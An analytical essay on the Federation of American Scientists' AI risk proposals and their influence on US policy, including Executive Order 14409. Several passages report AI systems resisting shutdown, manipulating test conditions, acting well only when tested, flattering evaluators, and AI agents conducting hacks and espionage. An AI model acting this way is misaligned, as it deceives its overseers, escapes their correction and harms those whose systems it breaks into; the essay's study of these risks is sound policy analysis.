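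AI is only a small part of Evans's diagnosis. Evans lists AI-enabled threats alongside gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a population, and cloud laboratories, which customers run remotely, as new challenges that the current system handles haphazardly. The case for reform would be much the same without AI. This fits the Federation's central claim, since AI mainly adds urgency here to a decades-old weakness.

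### Cheaper cyberattacks

The evidence is strongest in cybersecurity, where attackers already use AI. AI can search software for flaws, write convincing fraudulent messages and adjust an attack as defenders respond, so a small group can keep up attacks that once took many skilled people. The Federation of American Scientists cites a November 2025 report by Anthropic on what the company called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Its example of how far the damage could spread is NotPetya, malware that travelled by itself far beyond its original target and cost an estimated $10 billion or more. NotPetya did not need AI, so the example shows that the danger is an old one but not how much AI adds to it.

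How these risks interact matters most. For example, an attack on a power grid can cut communications and weaken a country's military readiness. If the country cannot tell who attacked it, it may retaliate against the wrong country or do nothing.

The Federation wants developers to give AI models with strong hacking abilities to vetted defenders, such as the operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing them widely. It also wants the government to fund AI tools that find and repair flaws. Someone would have to decide which defenders to trust, and a small hospital might wait longer for access than a large bank. Defenders would lose their head start once other developers released similar models, so the Federation also recommends ordinary precautions, such as backups and recovery plans.

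Findings in this field may date quickly. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* came out in January 2026 but summarises a meeting held in July 2025.

### War and propaganda

In 1995 Aftergood wrote about weapons with no person in the loop. The Federation of American Scientists now worries as much about operators who approve whatever the machine recommends. It cites press reports on Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, and says battlefield pressure in Ukraine has sped up the use of autonomous weapons. It advises checking whether operators have the time, information, training and authority to overrule the system.

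AI also makes it cheap to produce false material for particular audiences. In a crisis, a fake report of an attack could push leaders towards retaliation. The Federation admits that the effects of disinformation campaigns are hard to measure. It wants governments to decide in advance how they will communicate in an emergency and how much evidence they need before blaming anyone.

### Could AI itself be the danger?

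Some researchers think a capable AI system could itself become a threat. The Federation cites Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. The argument is that more resources make almost any ambitious goal easier to reach, and that a system cannot pursue a goal after it is shut down. A system could therefore come to resist its operators even if nobody gave it a hostile aim.

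Better DNA screening, software repair and crisis communication deal with much of the problem if AI only makes existing dangers worse. If AI can also act against people, governments need some way to detect this and stop it. The usual tools of security depend on an opponent that governments can identify, reassure or bargain with, and all three might be impossible with an AI system that had escaped control.

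The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) describes three widely differing views of cyber risk. People who think AI is overhyped consider the risk exaggerated. People who see AI as a normal technology expect defences to spread over the next couple of decades. A third group fears that AI systems will soon carry out sophisticated attacks beyond human control, and wants a radical change in regulation.

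The final report takes this third view more seriously than Kellett's title suggests. The Federation explains that the formula's terms overlap in this case, because a weakness in training or oversight can create the threat. For example, developers might reward a system for answers that please its evaluators, and so teach it to put approval above accuracy. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. If a company then gave it passwords and broad permissions, it would be in the position of a disloyal employee.

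As evidence, the Federation cites experiments in which models manipulated test conditions or resisted shutdown. It also reports the objection that many of these experiments were artificial and may have encouraged such behaviour. In May 2026 it judged that AI systems did not yet appear to have all the abilities needed for a full loss of control. The Hugging Face hack does not clearly fit either view, because hacking is an old danger but the attackers were AI agents.

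Aguirre's position shows that the two views are compatible, since AI could multiply old dangers now and become a new one later. When the final report came out, the Federation of American Scientists quoted Aguirre calling AI a "force multiplier". But the partners differ on how to address the risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI far more capable than people until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. The Federation does not propose a ban, and writes that addressing the risks "does not require halting innovation".

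The Federation wants the government to measure deceptive behaviour in models and track how much AI research AI systems do, since automating this research could sharply speed up progress. It also recommends research on containment and emergency shutdown, and exercises that rehearse a loss of control. These are sensible preparations, but the Federation does not say what legal powers the government would need in such an emergency, including who could order a company to shut a system down.

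## Has Washington acted on the Federation's AI proposals?

The government has done some of what the Federation asked for on AI, most closely in the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. There is little evidence that it did so because of the Federation, and no official statement crediting the Federation for an AI proposal has turned up. The government does not yet appear to have adopted the Federation's recommendations for improving Executive Order 14409 on frontier models.

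### How the Federation reaches the government

Anyone can comment on a rule that an agency proposes. The Federation sometimes also drafts replacement text that an official who agrees can copy. The Federation's *FAS Comment RE* (2026), on a plan to have political appointees review research grants, includes wording that would require an appointee to decide within 30 days. The Senate then passed a stopgap spending bill that would delay the plan, according to the Federation's *Congress is Back. Science Policy is About to Get Messy* (2026). But Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, had also pressed for changes, as had many other groups, so it is hard to say how much the Federation's comment mattered. It is also hard to say how much its AI proposals have influenced policy.

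The Federation also works directly with Congress by testifying at hearings, signing joint letters and endorsing bills. In 2024 it published 15 memos by outside experts on AI laws that Congress could pass.

Awards are another way to build relationships with politicians. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists gave AI Impact Awards to Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, at the gala that ended its project with the Future of Life Institute. It also honoured the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the campaigner Sneha Revanur and Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It invited five other members of Congress. An award may help the Federation get a politician's attention, but it isn't evidence that the winner adopted its ideas.

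The Federation also trains people to write proposals. More than 3,700 people applied to its Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship. On 26 October 2026, the Federation's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* announced the latest group working on AI safety. Their subjects include how the government tests frontier models before using them, protection against biological threats, and training the people who keep AI systems safe. The announcement cites recent incidents as reasons for urgency, including an OpenAI agent breaking into the data portal of Australia's public health system. The fellows have only just started, so it is too early to look for results.

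### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what a national plan for AI should contain, and the Federation sent in recommendations. The plan came out on 23 July. The following week the Federation published a review comparing parts of the plan with its own proposals.

The Federation's strongest claim is about how agencies buy AI. It had asked for a resource to guide them, and the plan included an AI procurement toolbox led by the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. The Federation wrote that this "closely mirrors" its recommendation. But other groups also wanted to make buying AI easier. *Comments to OSTP on Development of AI Action Plan* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, proposed standard contract terms for AI.

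The plan follows the Federation's proposals less closely on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The Federation had asked for shared benchmarks, a public collection of techniques and research agreements with AI companies. It also wanted agencies to favour interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes uses. In its review, the Federation welcomed the plan's emphasis on interpretability but did not say that the plan had adopted these measures.

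The Federation has a longer record on focused research organisations, which take on well-defined scientific problems that need a large, coordinated effort but won't soon make a profit. The idea is not specific to AI. The Federation first published on these organisations in 2020, and the 2025 plan supported them, which the Federation believed was the first time the US government had explicitly done so. The early date makes it more plausible that the Federation influenced the plan, but philanthropists had already put more than $100 million into these organisations, so officials could easily have heard of them elsewhere.

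The Federation's review cites no official who credited its comment, and no distinctive wording that the plan took from it. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the plan incorporated feedback from more than 10,000 public comments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes many of the plan's provisions as part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. The Federation may have helped form that consensus, but many others did too.

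The plan also went against the Federation's advice in places. It called for removing references to diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk. It also directed agencies to buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias", a standard the Federation considered too vague to apply consistently. The Federation warned that even the parts it liked would remain aspirations without money, staff and deadlines.

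The two sides also disagreed about state laws. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists (2025) urged Congress to reject a provision that would have made some broadband funding depend on states no longer enforcing their AI laws. Congress dropped the provision, and the Federation later credited Blackburn with getting it removed when it gave her the award. But within weeks of Congress dropping it, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) took up a similar idea, opposing federal AI funding for "states with burdensome AI regulations" while saying that the government should not interfere with "prudent laws".

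### Bills and budgets

An official has publicly credited the Federation at least once, though for something other than AI. In 2023, the Federation honoured Senator Chuck Schumer for his work on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. He thanked "so many" people and groups for their help, including the Federation. This is weak evidence that the Federation influenced even that law, because Schumer was accepting its award and the quotation comes from its own press release.

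In other cases the Federation backed a bill that already existed. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024) shows that senators introduced a bill on 18 April 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. More than three months later, in July, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) joined a letter signed by 50 groups, which asked the Senate Commerce Committee to give the institute that legal basis. The committee approved the bill two days later, but in September 2026 Garcia and Siegel Singh were still asking Congress to put CAISI, the institute's successor, into law.

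The House Science Committee approved three more AI bills in September 2024. They would have helped under-represented colleges do AI research, given small businesses guidance on AI, and paid for scholarships and teacher training. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) said it had endorsed all three but did not claim to have proposed them.

A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin is closer to the Federation's own recommendations. It would ban using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Biden and Xi had already agreed on a similar principle in 2024, so the idea was not the Federation's alone. The bill's other two main provisions would turn existing Pentagon guidelines into law.

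Even if Congress acted on the 2024 memos, it would be hard to assign credit. Robusto (2024), in *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists’ AI Legislation Policy Sprint*, announced that Americans for Responsible Innovation had written the memo on a system for reporting AI incidents. If such a system became law, that group would deserve at least as much credit as the Federation.

The Federation and its allies have had little success on funding. In April 2024, the Federation and more than 80 other signatories asked Congress to fund all the AI work that NIST had requested (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). In its later memo on Executive Order 14409, the Federation conceded that efforts to get CAISI a larger budget had not yet succeeded.

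Congress may soon offer the Federation more opportunities to advance its AI proposals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill* (2026) reported in November that the House Science Committee had marked up ten bipartisan AI bills since January 2025. Next year the committee will also work on renewing the CHIPS and Science Act.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Most of it, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with computer security. For example, it requires the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, through which the government and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and release fixes. This is separate from the clearinghouse for AI audits that Garcia and Siegel Singh proposed later.

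Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A company can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence.

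The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers do not take part. It also notes that the order provides no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for its clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn’t Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises the administration for giving in to industry pressure and cutting the review period from a planned 90 days to 30.

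Early access for trusted partners resembles the Federation's proposal to give vetted defenders powerful hacking models first. But the Federation is unlikely to have been the main source of the idea. The order does not credit anyone with it, and Anthropic had already limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview that spring because of the model's hacking abilities.

In its memo on the order, the Federation of American Scientists recommends two changes. The first is independent testing. The NSA helps set the benchmarks and decides which models meet them, so an error could go unnoticed and needlessly delay a harmless model or allow a dangerous one to be released without safeguards. The Federation wants the Defense Department to give the testing to federally funded research and development centres, non-profit organisations such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory that do research for the government. Their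 contracts restrict outside work, so AI companies could not pay them.

Suppose a company volunteers a new model. The Defense Department would assign it to one of the centres, which would test it on an isolated network against the classified benchmarks. The centre would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was unclear. The NSA's director would still make the final decision, but would have an outside assessment to consider.

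The Federation estimates that this would cost $30–75 million in the first year, with 15 to 30 evaluations a year initially. That is $1 million to $5 million per evaluation, including set-up costs. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1 per cent of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from such centres.

The centres would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the NSA, because it is part of the Defense Department, which funds them. The Federation concedes that the centres are not perfectly insulated but argues that they would improve on the present arrangement. This seems right, since a written assessment would at least make it harder for the director to ignore an awkward result. But the report would be classified, so the public would still have to trust the government.

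The second recommendation is for NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, at a one-off cost of $2.5 million. A partner might have to show what it would use a model for, keep the model secure and log its use. The Federation fears that without public criteria, early access would go to well-connected companies. It cites a CISA partnership with industry, founded in 2021, whose first members were mostly large firms such as Microsoft and Google Cloud. CISA's advisers later told the agency to make the membership rules clearer.

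Published criteria would help smaller organisations see whether they qualify, but a strict security test could still exclude them. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better defensive tools, but many may lack the staff to guard a powerful model. They might need help with security before they could qualify.

### Outside money and staff in government

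The Federation has also paid people to work inside the government. A 1971 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits, which can continue to pay them. In March and December 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping fund such jobs through the Federation. Grassley (2023), a Republican senator, summarised the reports in a letter to the White House science office. Schmidt's company, Schmidt Futures, reportedly could not fund the posts directly, but it gave money to the Federation's Day One Project. Through the Federation, Schmidt had helped pay more than two dozen officials in the Biden administration. He also had investments in several AI companies, which could benefit from the government's decisions.

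Schmidt Futures denied any undue influence in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), a reply to the first Politico story. The company was one of 20 contributors to the Federation's fund, and said that a neutral party administered the money and that it had no control over appointments. The science office's defenders told E&E News, for *Meet the climate and energy wonks in Biden’s embattled science office*, that using outside fellows had long been customary.

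An email that Politico obtained makes the arrangement look less neutral. In August 2021 a White House official wrote that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Biden. Aidinoff spent six weeks as a Federation fellow and then became the science office's acting chief of staff. The email links the company's money to a particular person, though it does not show that Schmidt Futures chose him. Grassley asked the office for its records on Federation-funded staff, but it is not known whether the office supplied them.

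The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* counted at least 24 Federation fellows in influential posts, many of them in areas that matched Schmidt's financial interests. In *Playing Both Sides*, written for the privacy group EPIC, Winters (2022) argued that the arrangement added to Schmidt's already significant influence on federal AI policy. These concerns about conflicts of interest are reasonable, but none of this evidence shows that a fellow got one of the Federation's AI proposals adopted.

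A different funder, the Future of Life Institute, paid for the Federation's recent project on AI and global risk. The institute has called for a ban on superintelligence, but the Federation has not adopted that position, which suggests that it kept some independence from its funder.
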